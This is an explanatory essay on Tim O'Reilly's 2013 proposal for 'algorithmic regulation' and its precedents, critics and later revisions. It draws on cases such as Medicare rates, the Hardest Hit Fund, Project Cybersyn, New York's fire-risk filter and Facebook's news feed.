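# Tim O'Reilly's 2013 essay on algorithmic regulation and his later proposals for governing AI

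## Where did the idea of algorithmic regulation come from?

The American technology publisher Tim O'Reilly gave the name "algorithmic regulation" to a way of governing borrowed from internet companies. The regulator decides what result it wants, measures in real time whether it is happening, adjusts its rules to the data, and periodically checks whether the rules themselves work. O'Reilly's favourite example was Google, whose engineers keep changing its search algorithms to push spam out of the results. He set out the idea at length in *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, the last chapter of *Beyond Transparency* (2013), a collection of essays from the non-profit Code for America on open data (machine-readable data that anyone can reuse). Ten years later, he proposed requiring AI companies to disclose the measurements they use to run their own products.

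O'Reilly came to government from the software business. He founded O'Reilly Media, which publishes computer books and runs technology conferences, and he did much to popularise the terms "open source" and "Web 2.0". In the interview *Tim O'Reilly talks algorithmic regulation*, he told Daniel Araya that his talent was for redrawing the "map" of a field when the usual one left something out. In 1997 and 1998, for instance, he noticed that the free software movement hardly mentioned the internet, although the internet also ran on software that its makers gave away. His writing on government similarly adds Google to a map that had left it out. An editor's note to *Tim O'Reilly talks to Code for America about the power of platforms*, on the blog E Pluribus Unum, disclosed that he sat on the board of Code for America, the book's publisher, and that his company supported the organisation.

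### Government as a platform

O'Reilly's idea of algorithmic regulation followed an earlier one, "government as a platform", which he began to promote in 2009 and developed in a 2010 essay of that name, reprinted in the journal *Innovations* in 2011. He used "platform" to mean a shared foundation, like those built by Microsoft, Google and Apple, on which other people make products that the owner never thought of. He wrote in September 2009, in a piece collected in his archive *Government 2.0*, that every big winner in the technology industry had been a platform company. He argued that government should therefore supply infrastructure, data and rules, and let others build the services.

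The essay's central image came from the political scientist Donald Kettl, who described citizens treating government as a vending machine. They put in taxes, take out whatever services officials have stocked, and shake the machine when nothing drops. O'Reilly wanted to replace it with a marketplace, where government provides the site and keeps order while the community brings the goods. Paul Maltby, then the Cabinet Office director responsible for open data in Britain, repeated the image in *Government as a platform* (2014) and called the idea one of the main intellectual drivers of the open data movement.

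Most of the essay's seven lessons are advice on building such a marketplace. Government should adopt open standards, so that anyone can connect a new service without asking permission. It should start with a simple system and let it evolve, because nobody can specify a complex one correctly in advance. It should also run programmes as experiments, expecting some to fail and revising those that do. Only Lesson 5 bears much on regulation. It covers data mining and what O'Reilly called implicit participation, the information people contribute merely by using a service. Someone who links to a web page or clicks on a search result unintentionally gives Google evidence about the page's quality, which Google uses in its rankings.

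O'Reilly used Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, as his example of what government could do with such evidence. He proposed that Medicare adjust its payment rates the way Google adjusts its algorithms, by measuring outcomes and changing the rates in response. Providers would earn less for treatments that did not help patients. This is a feedback loop, in which the measured effect of one action changes the next, and it contains most of what O'Reilly named algorithmic regulation the following year.

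His institutional model was the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and he took up a proposal from the health care debate of the time. *These people have big ideas about reforming health care*, printed in the Bend Bulletin in November 2009, argued for "a Fed for health". Twice a year an outside advisory board sent Congress evidence-based recommendations on Medicare rates, but Congress generally ignored them in deference to the industry groups that opposed any cut. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, set interest rates according to economic conditions, not politics. O'Reilly kept the comparison in his 2013 chapter, where he called central banking "probably the best example" of a government body that already works the way he recommends. He remarked that most people accept the need for it even when they would prefer a different interest rate.

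Congress tried something close to this for Medicare in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which created an Independent Payment Advisory Board to propose ways of slowing the growth of Medicare spending per person. The Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* explains that the health secretary had to put the proposals into effect unless Congress acted, for example by passing its own plan. The board never operated. Doctors and the health industry opposed it almost unanimously, according to AJMC's *Goodbye, IPAB* (2018), and Congress abolished it in February 2018. The board was required to target spending, not patients' health, so its failure doesn't test O'Reilly's feedback loop, but it is evidence against the hope that a technical body can take over a contested decision because central banks have done so. Central banks rely on a few published figures, and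 no comparable figure exists for the health of Medicare's patients.

### Open-ended systems and fixed outcomes

The 2010 platform essay and the 2013 chapter are in tension over whether a system's outcomes should be specified in advance. In August 2009 O'Reilly asked how to design a system "in which all of the outcomes aren't specified beforehand" but evolve as people use it, and he kept that aim in the 2010 essay. The 2013 chapter begins from "a deep understanding of the desired outcome". A regulator needs a target before it can compare measurements with it, whereas buyers and sellers in a marketplace can pursue their own purposes without agreeing on one.

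O'Reilly partly closed the gap. At a workshop on law in July 2010, he applied the platform analogy to legislation, complained that laws often fail to achieve the outcomes people want, and said, "We need to specify less and accomplish more." This approach fixes the goal but leaves the method open. Similarly, in the 2013 chapter, laws state goals, rights and limits, and regulations change constantly in pursuit of them. In an interview with the consultancy McKinsey, *Opening up open data*, he described credit-card fraud detection as an existing regulatory system and then asked what the regulatory system of government as a platform would look like, a comparison that makes regulation the part of the platform that keeps out cheats.

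That works well for spam and fraud, where almost everyone agrees on the goal. It works less well where people disagree about what they want, and the marketplace appealed partly because it let them go on disagreeing. Tim McCormick, a reader of the chapter, raised this with O'Reilly on Twitter in February 2014. He cited the "wicked problems" that the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described in 1973, where the parties' values conflict and so they cannot agree on what a solution would be. O'Reilly replied that being unable to solve every problem was no reason to ignore techniques that work better for others. McCormick went on to ask what the defined goal would be for San Francisco's housing policy. O'Reilly's reply is fair, but it limits algorithmic regulation to some problems, while the chapter presents it as a model for regulation in general.

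### The foreclosure post of 2011

The phrase "algorithmic regulation" apparently first appeared in O'Reilly's sense in a post on the social network Google+ on 19 September 2011, which McCormick copied onto his own website. The post was about a federal programme to help homeowners escape foreclosure. Eighteen months after President Obama had authorised $7.6 billion for it, O'Reilly wrote, about 7,500 homeowners had received money, while banks had foreclosed on 1.5 million homes. He blamed the programme's design. The government, he argued, should have set a goal for the number of mortgages to be relieved, or the conditions that would justify changing a loan, and left the banks to meet it, rather than building a bureaucracy to hand out grants. He thought officials should have concentrated on testing outcomes.

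O'Reilly then drew a comparison with Google. Its search quality team lets websites in, tests the quality of the results, and uses "algorithmic regulation" to remove the bogus ones. It does not write rules for admitting websites or employ a bureaucracy to approve each one. O'Reilly admitted the analogy was not exact, but called the idea central to all internet platforms and worth investigating for government.

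The programme was the Hardest Hit Fund, through which the Treasury paid state housing agencies to run their own schemes. O'Reilly's figure for homeowners was sound. PropertyGuru's *Slow start for US$7.6b fund to fight foreclosures* (2011), published on the day of his post, gives the same number as the Treasury's count up to 30 June. An audit the next spring by the special inspector general for the bank bailout also supported much of his diagnosis. It found that the Treasury had set the states no measurable goals, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Audit faults execution of program to aid homeowners* (2012). The Treasury replied that numerical goals would impose a "one-size-fits-all approach" on states that needed room to adapt.

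The same audit also counts against O'Reilly's remedy, because the banks were part of the problem. California, Nevada and Arizona offered to match any reduction a lender made to a borrower's debt. Of the large banks that serviced mortgages, only Bank of America agreed to take part, and housing counsellors told the newspaper that it rarely approved a reduction. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that owned or guaranteed 60% of the country's mortgages, refused, arguing that the offer would tempt borrowers to default. The Treasury said it had no power to compel anyone. A target for the banks would have needed a penalty to enforce it, and O'Reilly's post doesn't include one.

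The fund's later history did not settle whether it had worked, either. By September 2021, when every scheme had closed, the states had paid out $8.8 billion and helped 418,637 homeowners, including people who received help with a down payment, according to the US Treasury's *Hardest Hit Fund Third Quarter 2021 Performance Summary* (2021). Although the states had reported results every quarter, Congress's audit office concluded in *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2018) that the data were of limited use for judging the programme as a whole, because the Treasury had given the states no consistent method for setting targets and they interpreted the definitions of outcomes differently. O'Reilly was right that somebody should have been testing outcomes, but doing so would have taken a good deal of the administrative work that he hoped to save.

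By 2013 O'Reilly had broadened his focus from mortgages to finance in general. That April, an online discussion brought together people from Google Search and the Treasury to work on his proposal for overseeing the financial industry with the industry's own computing methods. The Living Library announced the discussion under the title *Reinvent Regulation*. His chapter in *Beyond Transparency* followed within months.

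### Two older traditions

O'Reilly presented these ideas as a lesson from Silicon Valley. His chapter lists three references: a newspaper report on the National Security Agency's data, a set of principles for open government data, and a speech by a White House official on regulatory reform. None comes from the two bodies of work that had dealt with his problem for decades. His ideas resemble that work in the ways described below, but he did not acknowledge its influence.

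Algorithmic regulation is more closely related to outcome-based regulation, which legal scholars usually call performance-based. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003), a standard account that summarises a 2002 workshop for officials and researchers, defines a performance standard as one that specifies the required outcome and leaves the means to whoever has to comply. It traces the idea back to the Code of Hammurabi, which required builders to make a house's walls solid without specifying how. Performance-based regulation had been official US policy since 1993, when President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 directed federal agencies to specify performance objectives wherever feasible. O'Reilly's complaint that regulators care about rules and forget results was therefore already familiar in Washington, although the 2003 article also notes that many standards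 still prescribed particular technologies or procedures.

They suggest this is because a performance standard is only as good as the agency's ability to specify, measure and monitor performance, and reliable information is sometimes close to impossible to get. A continuous monitor on a smokestack supplies the sort of data O'Reilly has in mind. But regulators can't wait for meltdowns to judge the safety of a nuclear power station, so they have to rely on computer simulations and may end up prescribing the simulation methods in detail. Fourteen years later, Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, found that the approach was almost universally praised but still supported mainly by theory and conjecture.

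O'Reilly added to this tradition the idea of a regulator that continually adjusts its rules. Under a performance standard, the regulated firm chooses its methods, and the standard stays fixed until the agency rewrites it. Google's spam team continually changes its own rules, and websites have to keep up. The 2011 post conflates the two arrangements. The banks in it have a target to meet, which is an ordinary performance standard, and only the search engine regulates algorithmically. Medicare, in the 2010 essay, is a better example because the government itself keeps adjusting the rates.

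The precedent for rules that change in response to measurements is cybernetics, the study of control through feedback that developed after the Second World War around the mathematician Norbert Wiener and others. The critic Evgeny Morozov made the connection in 2014 while attacking O'Reilly's politics. The historian Eden Medina (2015) developed it in detail in *Rethinking algorithmic regulation* through the case of Project Cybersyn, a computer system that Salvador Allende's socialist government began to build in Chile in 1971.

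By the end of that year the government had taken over more than 150 enterprises and had little experience of running them. Fernando Flores, an engineer at the state development agency, wrote to the British management consultant and cybernetician Stafford Beer for advice, and together they assembled a team. Chile had about fifty computers, and the project could use one, which the team linked to the factories by telex. Each factory sent in ten to twelve figures a day on raw materials, energy and the share of workers present, which served as a measure of worker satisfaction. Statistical software compared the figures with a normal range, tried to predict where they were heading, and raised an alarm when something looked wrong. The factory then had a set period to solve the problem itself before the government could step in.

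Medina applies O'Reilly's four steps to this system. The desired outcome was higher industrial production. Daily telex figures measured it in as near to real time as Chile's equipment allowed. The software detected changes that threatened production and alerted officials and managers, who could then adjust policy. The fourth step, checking whether the algorithms were correct, hardly took place because the military coup of 11 September 1973 ended both the government and the project. Medina finds it easy to imagine that such checks would have come with time.

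Cybersyn fits the first three steps well, though the third only loosely, because its software raised an alarm and left the remedy to people. The missing fourth step matters more, because without it nobody can say whether the system regulated well. Cybersyn's best-known success came during a 1972 strike that grew to include 40,000 truck drivers, when the government used the telex network to find out which roads were open and to direct supplies. That success depended on fast communication and had little to do with the statistical feedback loop.

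Medina draws a different lesson from the comparison, about who controls such a system. Beer wanted factory workers, rather than engineers, to build the models of their own factories, because they knew the shop floor best and would feel less alienated from their work. Medina adds a benefit Beer did not mention, which is that building the models would have helped workers understand how the system regulated them. The system also used only a small number of indicators, so the state could not see most of what went on in a factory. Medina grants that coding workers' knowledge into software might have weakened them in the long run, but notes that the Chilean designers treated these as political questions from the start. Medina ends by suggesting that instead of making law behave more like an algorithm, as O'Reilly proposed, people might look for ways to make algorithms function more like law, with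 public scrutiny of how they are developed and adopted.

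## How was algorithmic regulation supposed to work?

In *Beyond Transparency*, O'Reilly used the word "regulation" the way an engineer would. A car's electronics regulate the mix of fuel and air in the engine, and a doctor regulates the dose of a drug so that it kills cancer cells and spares healthy ones. O'Reilly counted spam filters, credit-card fraud checks and search engines as regulation too. He argued that all of these systems have the same four parts: a clear outcome, real-time measurement, algorithms (by which he meant sets of rules) that adjust to new data, and a periodic review of the algorithms themselves. He later told Araya that in government, when rules produce the wrong results, officials keep enforcing them and things get worse.

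### Google and spam

Google wants its search results to be useful, but spammers keep inventing tricks to get their own pages near the top whether or not anyone finds them useful. Google cannot observe usefulness directly, so it records what people do after they click on a result. If they stay away, or come back much later, Google counts a "long click" and takes it as a sign that the page helped. If they come straight back and try another link, it counts a "short click", and a page that collects enough of these drops in the rankings. The judgment in the US antitrust case against Google, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, confirms that Google collects data on whether users click back from a page and how quickly.

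Google routinely demotes individual pages, but when it discovers a new kind of spam, it changes the ranking rules, which affects every site using the trick at once.

The fourth step needs a check that doesn't depend on the same clicks, because clicks only approximate usefulness. A page that wastes ten minutes of a reader's time can still produce a long click. To notice such failures, Google uses human raters. O'Reilly described tens of thousands of people who run searches that Google gives them and report whether they found what they were looking for. If enough of them say no, Google adjusts the algorithms.

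### Laws, regulations and central banks

O'Reilly wanted laws that set goals, rights, authorities and limits broadly enough to last, and regulations that officials update constantly, as programmers update code. He admired short statutes. The 1956 act that created the interstate highways was 29 pages long, while the 2010 health care reform was nearly 2,000.

He also told a story about Gordon Bruce, a former chief information officer of Honolulu who came from the private sector. Bruce heard that a change he wanted was against the law. When he asked to see the law, it turned out to be a regulation, and the regulation turned out to be a policy that some official had introduced twenty years before. The story supports O'Reilly's complaint that rules stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. The drawback of his remedy is that regulators decide more when laws specify less.

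O'Reilly's model for government was the central bank. He argued that people accept central banks' decisions because the desired outcomes are clear, the banks regularly report on them using public data, and they adjust when they miss them. This list omits the fourth step. The measurement is also slow by Google's standards, since O'Reilly told Araya that central bankers meet quarterly to adjust a few "knobs and levers" such as interest rates. These decisions are made by people who read published figures and use their judgement, so the example supports clear goals and public measurement better than it supports algorithms.

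### The SEC after Madoff

O'Reilly's example of a regulator that could not keep up was the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. Bernie Madoff and Allen Stanford had each run a huge Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money. Afterwards the SEC began using statistical models to flag hedge funds whose returns looked suspiciously high. The law firm Vedder Price reported in *Recent SEC Enforcement Actions Signal Shift to More Proactive Approach* that the agency was focusing on funds that steadily beat market indexes by 3%.

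O'Reilly approved of the flagging but objected to the "long loop of investigation and negotiation" that followed in each case. The agency's announcements show this pattern. In December 2011 the SEC (2011) announced four enforcement actions from the programme. In one, it accused the portfolio manager Michael Balboa of overstating the value of a fund's holdings by as much as $163 million in 2008, three years earlier. Ten months later the SEC (2012) brought another case, against Yorkville Advisors, a firm that had once managed $1 billion. O'Reilly wrote that Google would simply have changed the rules. He wanted the consequences of bad behaviour to be "systemic, rather than subject to haphazard enforcement".

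The comparison leaves out the difference in stakes. A site that Google wrongly demotes loses visitors, whereas Balboa faced arrest. An unusual return is a reason to investigate someone, not proof of fraud. It is also unclear which rule the SEC should have changed, since lying to investors was already illegal. The nearest equivalent to Google's response would be a new rule for every fund, such as requiring someone independent of the manager to obtain prices for rarely traded assets, but O'Reilly did not propose one.

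### A speed limit that changes with the weather

O'Reilly imagined a speed limit that rises and falls with traffic and weather. He did not work out the details, so all the figures in this example are invented.

Suppose that 4,000 people a year are injured on a state's highways, where the speed limit is 65 mph. The legislature passes a law that sets a goal of cutting injuries to 3,000 a year, caps the speed limit at 75 mph, and bans storing the location of drivers who keep to the limit. The law leaves everything else to the road agency.

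The agency divides the network into 500 stretches. Each has about eight injuries a year, far too few to guide this afternoon's limit, so the agency measures rain, dense traffic and hard braking, which tend to come before crashes. Its algorithm posts 75 mph on a dry, quiet road, 50 in heavy rain and 45 in dense traffic. When hard braking on a stretch becomes unusually common, the algorithm lowers the limit there by another 5 mph.

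A year later, with the same amount of traffic, injuries have fallen to 3,600. On dry roads they are down from 2,400 to 1,400, but on wet roads they are up from 1,600 to 2,200. Crash reports show that drivers brake sharply where the sign changes from 75 to 50, and the car behind runs into them. The agency therefore rewrites the algorithm to lower the limit in stages. This is O'Reilly's fourth step, and the agency could not have taken it without tracking injuries as well as hard braking.

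It would have learned even less by counting speeding tickets. Suppose tickets fell by half over the same year because the limit on clear roads now matched the speed people drove. An agency that judged itself by tickets would have announced a success while wet roads became more dangerous. O'Reilly made the same point when he wrote that the purpose of a speed limit is safe roads, not slow cars. But a limit of 30 mph everywhere would probably prevent still more injuries, so the legislature would also have to decide how much longer people should spend travelling, which can't be determined from sensor data.

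### Where the measurements come from

The chapter describes three sources of data: disclosure by companies, ratings by customers, and sensors. O'Reilly wrote only a few paragraphs about disclosure, but he built on them when he turned to AI a decade later, using companies' financial accounts as his model.

O'Reilly's starting point was that financial regulation already depends on disclosure. Regulators require firms to publish data in a form that is easy to analyse. Regulators use the data, and so do investors and analysts who want to know whether a firm is sound, so people with their own money at stake do some of the checking. O'Reilly argued that regulators have in effect required open data, and that this makes the market "more transparent and self-policing".

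For this to work, O'Reilly thought data should be timely, complete and machine-readable. He considered paper reports, PDFs and quarterly releases much less useful. Outsiders who can load the data directly into their own software can look for problems and build services, such as tools that help consumers compare products. He cited the Treasury's "Smart Disclosure" initiative and the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as efforts in this direction. With this outside help, the regulator can spend more of its time on "truly serious malefactors". He gave open data a role in the second and fourth steps, since the same published figures guide adjustments and let outsiders judge whether the regulation is working.

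Disclosure suits the platform idea better than the rest of the chapter does, because lenders, investors and journalists can use the same accounts for different purposes. Its weakness is that the regulated firm supplies the figures. According to the SEC, Balboa arranged for two brokers to pass invented prices to the fund's outside valuation agent and auditor, who were supposed to check its figures. Machine-readable data would have made the invented prices easier to analyse, but no more accurate.

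O'Reilly was most enthusiastic about reputation systems, in which a platform uses ratings to decide who may keep trading on it. Cities license taxis to ensure safety, quality and availability, but he thought the rules did a poor job on the last two. Uber asks every passenger to rate the driver and removes drivers who give poor service. He concluded that reputation ensures good service better than "any amount of government regulation". He said that at Lyft and Sidecar, where people gave rides in their own cars, reputation had replaced regulation entirely, "seemingly with no ill effect". He said much the same of Airbnb, and advised governments to study these companies instead of fighting them.

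The chapter gives no data to support these judgements, and ratings can only measure what customers can notice. A passenger can tell that a driver is rude but not that the brakes are worn. One of O'Reilly's own examples suggests a better arrangement. San Francisco, Code for America and the review site Yelp had developed a standard called LIVES, which puts health inspectors' findings about a restaurant's kitchen next to diners' reviews of its food and service.

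Sensors were the third source. London already read number plates to charge drivers entering the centre, and O'Reilly expected tolls to vary with actual traffic. Parking meters could charge more at busy times and direct drivers to free spaces. Satellite positioning could allow a charge per mile to replace petrol taxes, or allow a ticket to be issued every time a driver broke the speed limit. He acknowledged that most people would find automatic tickets "intrusive and alarming".

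### From arithmetic to automation

O'Reilly expected agencies to begin with something simpler, often just arithmetic on data they already had. He once asked how many people used a government job-search site for veterans that cost $5 million a year. The answer was "a couple of hundred", or roughly $25,000 per user. When he asked a senior official at the General Services Administration whether anyone routinely calculated the cost per user of government websites, the official said it would be a good idea.

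Manual measures like this were "only an essential first step". Once officials had reliable data and knew that acting on it worked, they should start to automate the action. O'Reilly was warier in his interview with Araya. He said he disliked the word "automation" because the best tools make people more capable rather than replacing them. He also said he had come to regret the name "algorithmic regulation" because it was an easy target for people hostile to technology.

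One of his examples of the manual stage was New York City's search for illegally converted apartments. Landlords were dividing up houses, basements and garages without permission, often leaving tenants with no safe way out of a fire. Michael Flowers, the city's chief analytics officer, described the project in "Beyond Open Data", another chapter of the book. The city received more than 20,000 complaints a year about such buildings, mostly through its 311 hotline. Neighbours who had never been inside were often guessing, and only 8% of the complaints led inspectors to a serious hazard.

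Inspectors used to take complaints in the order they arrived, according to the Mayor's Office of Data Analytics, which Flowers ran. After fires killed five people in the spring of 2011, his analysts combined five years of fire records with data on buildings from 19 agencies. They found that the features linked to more fires included a building's age, earlier complaints, unpaid taxes and mortgage liens. They then scored each new complaint and sent inspectors to the riskiest addresses first.

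Flowers's chapter gives the hit rate only for the period before the change, but he gave both rates in a 2012 interview on O'Reilly Media's website. Inspectors had been finding conditions bad enough to order people out of the building on 13% of visits, and the new system raised that to 70% to 80%. The higher figure covers only the riskiest 5% of complaints. Other official figures are lower. In the 2011 pilot, The Habitat Group reported, inspectors had to vacate about 40% of the flagged buildings, against a citywide average of 3%. By December 2013, the Mayor's Office of Data Analytics was describing, in *NYC by the Numbers* (2013), a filter that flagged 30% of complaints and caught 70% of the dangerous ones. Fewer than 8% of all complaints were dangerous, so at most about 19% of the flagged ones would have been.

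The baselines of 3%, 8% and 13% presumably count different things, but much of the remaining difference between the figures comes from how many complaints the city flagged. A shorter list has a higher hit rate but misses more of the dangerous apartments. In the 2012 figures, the riskiest 5% of complaints contained less than a third of them. All these figures indicate that the city got better at choosing where to go first, though the algorithm may not explain all of the improvement, because the city changed who inspected and how soon at the same time as it changed the order of visits. A joint team from the fire and buildings departments visited the flagged addresses within 48 hours, which The Habitat Group said greatly improved the chances of getting in.

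Deaths in fires were too rare to show whether the filter worked, so Flowers's team used orders to vacate as an early sign. The filter got inspectors to the worst illegal apartments sooner, and Flowers measured this benefit as a reduction in "fire-risk days". He wrote that it would not change the total number of illegal apartments they found, because they eventually followed up every complaint.

By the end of 2013, New York had automated the scoring. A program assessed each hotline complaint and labeled its risk before it was printed at a local buildings office. Inspectors could still reorder the list, and they decided what to do at each address. The housing code did not change, so the city had automated only the choice of where to inspect. O'Reilly's third step goes further by changing the rules themselves in response to data.

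Flowers assumed that inspectors would eventually find every reported apartment, but that also depended on their getting inside. CBS News found in *Data reveals Department of Buildings' struggle to inspect illegally converted homes* that they got in about 47% of the time in 2011 and only 29% to 34% of the time in later years. In the 2025 fiscal year the rate was 26.9%, against a target of 44%, according to the New York City Department of Buildings. Honan (2016) reported in *Number of Illegally Converted Apartments Busted by City Plummets Since 2012* that orders to vacate illegal conversions fell by more than half in the three years after 2012. Orders could have fallen because there were fewer dangerous apartments or because inspectors got into fewer of them, and the measure Flowers chose cannot distinguish between the two.

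The filter also inherits any bias in the complaints. The New York City Comptroller's 2025 *Audit of the New York City Department of Buildings' Enforcement* found that enforcement against one- and two-family homes still depended mainly on complaints. Seven of the ten districts with the most heavily penalised homes had incomes below the city's median. The auditors pointed out that the department could not know whether these districts had the most violations or just the most complaints, and a program that only ranks complaints would not show which was true.

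The city's fire department provides a better example of the fourth step. Its first system for ranking buildings by fire risk used weights from focus groups. Analysts compared its rankings with real fires and found that it did about as well as choosing buildings at random, and at first slightly worse. They recalculated the weights from past fires, and the Mayor's Office of Data Analytics reported that inspecting the top 25% of buildings would now find about 70% of the dangerous ones. The analysts tested the new model against past fires too, which may overstate its accuracy.

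### The risks O'Reilly conceded

O'Reilly accepted that his method would give regulators more power and that this could lead to abuses. He was particularly concerned about "mission creep", in which an agency collects data for one purpose and then finds other uses for it. For example, the National Security Agency had gathered data to fight terrorism abroad, and other agencies were already asking for that data to pursue domestic crimes, including copyright infringement. He proposed collecting the data but strictly limiting any use beyond the original purpose.

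New York's filter shows how hard it would be to draw that line. It worked because the city predicted fires using tax and mortgage records, which nobody had collected for fire safety. Flowers said his office respected its legal duties on privacy, and few people would object to the result. But a strict version of O'Reilly's safeguard would have prohibited the filter, which he considered a success.

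O'Reilly suggested protecting privacy by collecting less data. A system that checks drivers' speed also detects their location, but it need not store the locations of drivers who stay within the speed limit, and data for traffic control could be anonymous. He also called for a "strenuous discussion" of what people give up and what they get in return.

Secrecy was a harder problem for O'Reilly. Google hides many details of its algorithms because spammers would exploit them, and card companies hide their fraud checks for the same reason. O'Reilly still thought competition kept Google honest. The web is open to any search engine, and users can judge the results and move to Microsoft's Bing if Google starts favouring its advertisers. Drivers cannot move to a rival road agency, so a government needs other checks. He proposed that regulators copy Google's use of human raters and test their systems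 against the original goal of the law as well as the current rules. He also wanted the data behind their decisions to be open to audit and, "whenever possible", to the public. He did not say who would carry out the audits, or how a driver could contest an automatic ticket.

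## Which objections hold, and what has happened since?

Within a year of the chapter's publication, critics had objected to all four of O'Reilly's steps. He took up some of their points in *WTF?* (2017), a book on technology and the economy. Its chapter on regulation, which O'Reilly Media has put online, reuses much of the 2013 text with changes.

In 2017, O'Reilly reused sentences from the 2013 essay but replaced "algorithmic regulation" with "responsive regulation". He gives no reason for the switch, but his remark to Araya that the old name was an easy target may explain it. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) had already used the new name for a different idea, a regulator that begins with persuasion and moves up to penalties. O'Reilly's method hardly changed. All four steps remain, although the first now requires a "clear" understanding of the outcome instead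 of a "deep" one.

### Whose outcome?

In *The rise of data and the death of politics*, a Guardian essay, Morozov (2014) granted that algorithmic regulation could make existing laws more efficient to administer. He objected that O'Reilly treats the goal as settled and the method as a technical matter, when people disagree about both. Everybody wants health, education and security, but whether to provide them through the market or the state is a political choice that affects what people get. O'Reilly's fourth step is to check whether the algorithms are working, and Morozov wanted to ask "for whom are they working?"

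Morozov's example was the *redditometro*, an Italian tool that compares what people spend with the income they declare. It can catch people who understate their earnings, but not the very rich families who move money offshore or get exemptions written into the law, whom he considered the real culprits. The tool could therefore meet its target while the people responsible for much of the lost revenue continued to avoid tax.

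Morozov also doubted that efficiency was the right test for a welfare state, because he saw its purpose as relieving people of certain anxieties so that they could get on with their lives. He cited a think tank's proposal to give tax rebates to Britons who stay slim, stop smoking or keep their blood sugar down. Such a scheme might improve every figure it collected and still leave people more anxious. O'Reilly had advised governments to adopt reputation systems wherever those systems had "no demonstrable ill effects", but applying that test requires first deciding what counts as an ill effect.

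O'Reilly partly answers this in his reply to McCormick about wicked problems, where he says that unsolved cases are no reason to ignore methods that work elsewhere. Nearly everyone agrees on the goal for some problems, and *WTF?* gives a good example. Diego Molano Vega, a former Colombian minister, told O'Reilly that fines and three-year investigations had failed to stop phone companies from dropping calls. He replaced them with a rule that the companies must refund every dropped call, and after a year and $33 million in refunds the problem was solved. The only evidence is the minister's own account, but the rule includes the penalty that O'Reilly's 2011 proposal for the banks lacked.

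The reply does not answer Morozov, because tax evasion is also a problem where most people agree on the goal. It also assumes that officials can tell in advance which problems are suitable. Lambert Strether, in *Algorithmic Regulation, “Code is Law,” and the Case of Ferguson*, a 2014 post on the blog Naked Capitalism, argued that they often can't. Some suburbs of St Louis raised half of their general revenue from traffic tickets, so a system that changed how police enforced speed limits for the sake of safety would also have changed how those towns paid for their services. Strether guessed, without evidence, that 80% of the problems that look tractable are really wicked. The St Louis case is as much an argument against funding towns from fines as against smarter speed limits, but it does show that an agreed goal can conceal a dispute over money.

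In *WTF?* O'Reilly allowed for more disagreement, writing that being very specific about a regulation's objectives lets both sides debate them frankly and then agree on how to measure success and revise the rule. He was less patient with disagreement in practice. He once told Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, that his publishing company's data showed online piracy to be a smaller problem than supporters of an anti-piracy bill claimed. She answered that Congress had to balance Silicon Valley's interests against Hollywood's. O'Reilly was shocked, and compared this to Google's search team reserving a third of the top results for spammers. He thought a representative should gather data and decide on behalf of the public. But his data came from his own company, which was an interested party, and no figure for lost sales would settle how far the law should restrict websites to protect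 film studios.

O'Reilly's later account of central banks gives Morozov's question its best support. In 2013 central banks were his model for government because their goals were clear. Another chapter of the book, *Our Skynet Moment*, draws on the political economist Mark Blyth to describe how the goal changed. After the Second World War, Western governments aimed at full employment. From the 1970s they aimed at low inflation instead, and the Federal Reserve achieved it by the early 1980s, but doing so brought very high interest rates and unemployment. Inflation helps people who owe money and hurts people who own capital. Both targets were clear and easy to measure, but each suited some people better than others. O'Reilly doesn't connect this history to his earlier praise for central banks.

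### What the measurements miss

In 2013 O'Reilly wrote that at Lyft reputation had replaced regulation entirely. *WTF?* contains a different account from Lyft co-founder Logan Green. California's regulator, whose main concern was passenger safety, approved the service because Lyft promised to combine satellite tracking of every ride, ratings, and careful vetting of drivers. Ratings were therefore one part of a regulated system. O'Reilly also softened his general claim that reputation beats regulation. By 2017 he wrote only that "a strong argument can be made" that reputation was better at weeding out bad drivers.

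In 2015, Benjamin Edelman, Michael Luca and Dan Svirsky ran a field experiment to test what ratings overlook on Airbnb, which O'Reilly had praised on the same grounds. For the resulting paper, *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy*, they sent about 6,400 hosts requests from invented guests who differed only in their names. Hosts accepted about 50% of requests from guests with distinctively white names and 42% of those from guests with distinctively African American names.

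Airbnb's ratings could not reveal this discrimination, because guests review a host only after a stay. A host who turns away Black guests can keep a perfect score from the guests he accepts. Edelman and his colleagues proposed hiding guests' names and photographs or letting more guests book instantly without a host's approval.

The invented guests, however, had no reviews. In *Reducing Discrimination with Reviews in the Sharing Economy* (2020), Ruomeng Cui, Jun Li and Dennis Zhang found a gap of 19 percentage points between the two groups of names on Airbnb, which was no longer statistically significant once a guest had a single positive review. This favours O'Reilly's view that reputation can do some of a regulator's work. But a guest can get that review only after a first host has accepted them.

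Strether raised a cruder problem with measurement, false reporting of the kind the SEC had alleged in Balboa's case. The Environmental Integrity Project, an environmental group, had alleged that 33 companies used diesel fuel without a permit to frack at least 351 wells between 2010 and July 2014, and that some altered their records to hide it. The example partly supports O'Reilly, though, because the group found the wells and the altered records by searching an industry-backed database. He had said that outsiders would do this kind of checking if they had the data.

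By 2017 O'Reilly was more worried about measuring the wrong thing accurately. Every algorithm on a big platform optimizes some quantity, which he called its "fitness function" and computer scientists usually call an objective function. *What’d I miss?*, his article on what had happened since he finished the book, uses Facebook's news feed as its example of an algorithm that its makers could no longer control. Facebook designed the feed to show people more of what they liked, shared and commented on, and expected this to bring friends closer together. But fake and fiercely partisan stories also attract likes and comments, so the feed spread those too, and spammers and Russian propagandists took advantage. O'Reilly compared the result to the sorcerer's apprentice in Disney's *Fantasia*, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop.

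Facebook had followed the first three of O'Reilly's four steps. It had a goal, measured people's responses in real time, and kept adjusting its algorithm to them. A faster feedback loop would only have made things worse, because likes were a poor measure of friendship. In 2013 he had complained mostly about officials who never looked at results and had presented internet companies as the ones that did, but now those companies were examples of failure too.

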